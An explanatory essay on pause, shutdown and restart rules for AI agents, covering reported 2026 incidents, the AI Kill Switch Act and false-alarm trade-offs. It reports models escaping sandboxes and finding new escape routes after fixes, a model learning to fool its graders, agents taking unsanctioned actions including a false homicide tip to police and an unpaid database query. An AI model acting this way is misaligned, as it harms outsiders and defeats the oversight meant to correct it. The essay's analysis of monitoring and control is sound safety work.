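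OpenAI disclosed a warning sign on July 20, the day before its announcement about Hugging Face. It had paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On August 18 it announced a broader pause because of the Hugging Face breach and tests suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Smaller runs and tests continued.

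About a month later, agents escaped through the DNS gap, and OpenAI paused training again. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient. The July 7 restart had gone wrong in a similar way, when OpenAI repaired the known escape route and the agents found another.

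Anthropic had begun pausing work months before it reported any break-ins by its models. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to fool its graders. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and exploitable scoring, and put each back only after repairing it. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job. These criteria are the closest either company has come to publishing a restart rule set in advance, though they applied to employees changing jobs, not to restarting an agent.

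The incidents reported in July and August led to more pauses. The British government tested Claude Mythos 5 with live internet access and its hacking safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Any sensible limit on the rate of such runs would have stopped the test, and a rule to stop after any action of this kind would have ended it at the first such run. The UK AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

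Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August. Some environments stayed off until someone could review them by hand, and others until an improved monitor was ready. Outside testers now have to confirm that a task can be solved before they give it to an agent, which is sensible because many of the tasks in OpenAI's test had never been solved by any model.

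These conditions mostly require precautions. Anthropic restarted its tests when it had a monitor that blocks escape attempts, stronger isolation and a set of rules for outside testers. These are all worth having, but a company can adopt them without learning how often its agents still misbehave. OpenAI's experience in September shows the danger of relying on upgrades alone. A good restart rule would also require a result, such as a number of runs without an attempted escape.

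### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip went to the department's spam folder (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026) and never reached detectives (Police1, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026). Anthropic took about two months to find the tip and told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

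Inventing evidence in a murder inquiry is an obvious candidate for a threshold based on the kind of incident. But a threshold can't stop an agent until monitoring detects the incident. In this case, a spam filter did more than anything Anthropic had in place. If the same fault had produced a tip every week, eight more could have followed before anyone looked.

Anthropic published the case on October 9 along with others from its tests and internal use. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one case Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic considered these actions to have had minimal real-world impact and to be much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

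Anthropic nevertheless switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. This is a good example of a narrow step, since the tests can continue without the part that endangered outsiders. The drawback is that some tests deliberately use live websites to see how Claude handles real tasks. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives no number of incidents, transcripts or affected runs. Anthropic has said that the new tools blocked every case it described, but its engineers already knew about those cases. Without a rate, or a definition of "reliably", outsiders can't tell how demanding the condition for restarting is.

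Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a related criticism of both companies' pauses. He told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The criticism is fair, although ad hoc decisions to stop are still much better than none.

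### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarises as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The bill is not known to have advanced since.

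The requirement to keep a working switch is the easier part to defend because it costs little compared with building the system and includes steps short of a full shutdown. OpenAI's failure in September also shows that even a leading laboratory can't assume it has a working switch.

The power to order a shutdown is more controversial. Charles (2026) warns in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* that a government could shut down AI "on a whim". As Rozen summarises it, the definition sets a threshold by kind, but its edges are very vague because frontier models often do things their developers didn't intend, many of which carry some risk. A list of acts, such as breaking into an outside network or disabling a monitor, would give officials less discretion, give companies more warning, and be easier for a judge to review.

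The bill wouldn't reach most deployers. The print shop's agent might run on one of the most powerful models, but federal officials wouldn't hear about $4,000 of paper, and shutting down the whole model to stop one shop's agent would be disproportionate. Someone much closer to the agent has to be able to stop it.

### False alarms, and who should decide

The wholesaler's rule of stopping an agent after two incidents would stop some good agents and miss some bad ones. Suppose that good agents average one serious incident per 10,000 tasks and bad ones average four. Over 5,000 tasks, the rule would stop 9% of the good agents and miss 41% of the bad ones. Stopping at the first incident would miss only 14% of the bad ones, but it would stop 39% of the good ones.

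Over the next 5,000 tasks, a good agent is worth $15,000 and a bad one loses $60,000. Stopping at the first incident is therefore cheaper if more than about one agent in five is bad. So a wholesaler should be quicker to stop a new and barely tested agent than one that has worked well elsewhere for a year.

A false alarm does less harm when the stop is short. An hour's pause to read the logs costs the wholesaler a few hundred dollars at most, while a two-week halt might lose it a client. The threshold should therefore be low for a brief pause and higher for a long shutdown. A few agents do work that people depend on from minute to minute, such as sending ambulances, and even a short stop can hurt someone. Before setting any threshold for these agents, the deployer needs a human crew or an older system ready to take over.

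Too many false alarms can also make reviewers more likely to dismiss real warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The reviewers may simply have been busy, but anyone whose own project is waiting for a restart has an incentive to judge a warning to be a false positive.

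For the same reason, different people should decide whether to stop an agent and whether to restart it. Anyone on duty should be able to stop an agent without asking permission, and without suffering for it if the alarm is false. A mistaken stop usually wastes some hours of work. Restarting is less urgent and more tempting, so it should require the agreement of someone who doesn't depend on the agent's output. At a large laboratory, this could be a committee like those that monitor drug trials, with outside members and access to the logs. OpenAI had outsiders, including METR and the security company CrowdStrike, review the Hugging Face breach afterwards. Outsiders who could also refuse a restart would have been more useful in early July, when OpenAI took only two days to decide.

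Governments also sometimes decide when an agent must stop. Anthropic disabled a new model after a White House security directive, according to a headline linked in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Officials have no stake in the product's revenue, but they probably know less about the system than its engineers and may have political reasons for acting. This power works best as a backstop when a company won't stop an agent that is endangering outsiders.

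The print shop has no committee, and its owner can't independently review her own decisions. Her provider could fill part of the gap by automatically pausing the agent when it uses an unfamiliar account, and by requiring her to state what she has changed before she restarts it. She could still give a false answer. But if she wrote that she had removed the client's password when she hadn't, the client's lawyer could easily use that statement to show what she knew on Tuesday.
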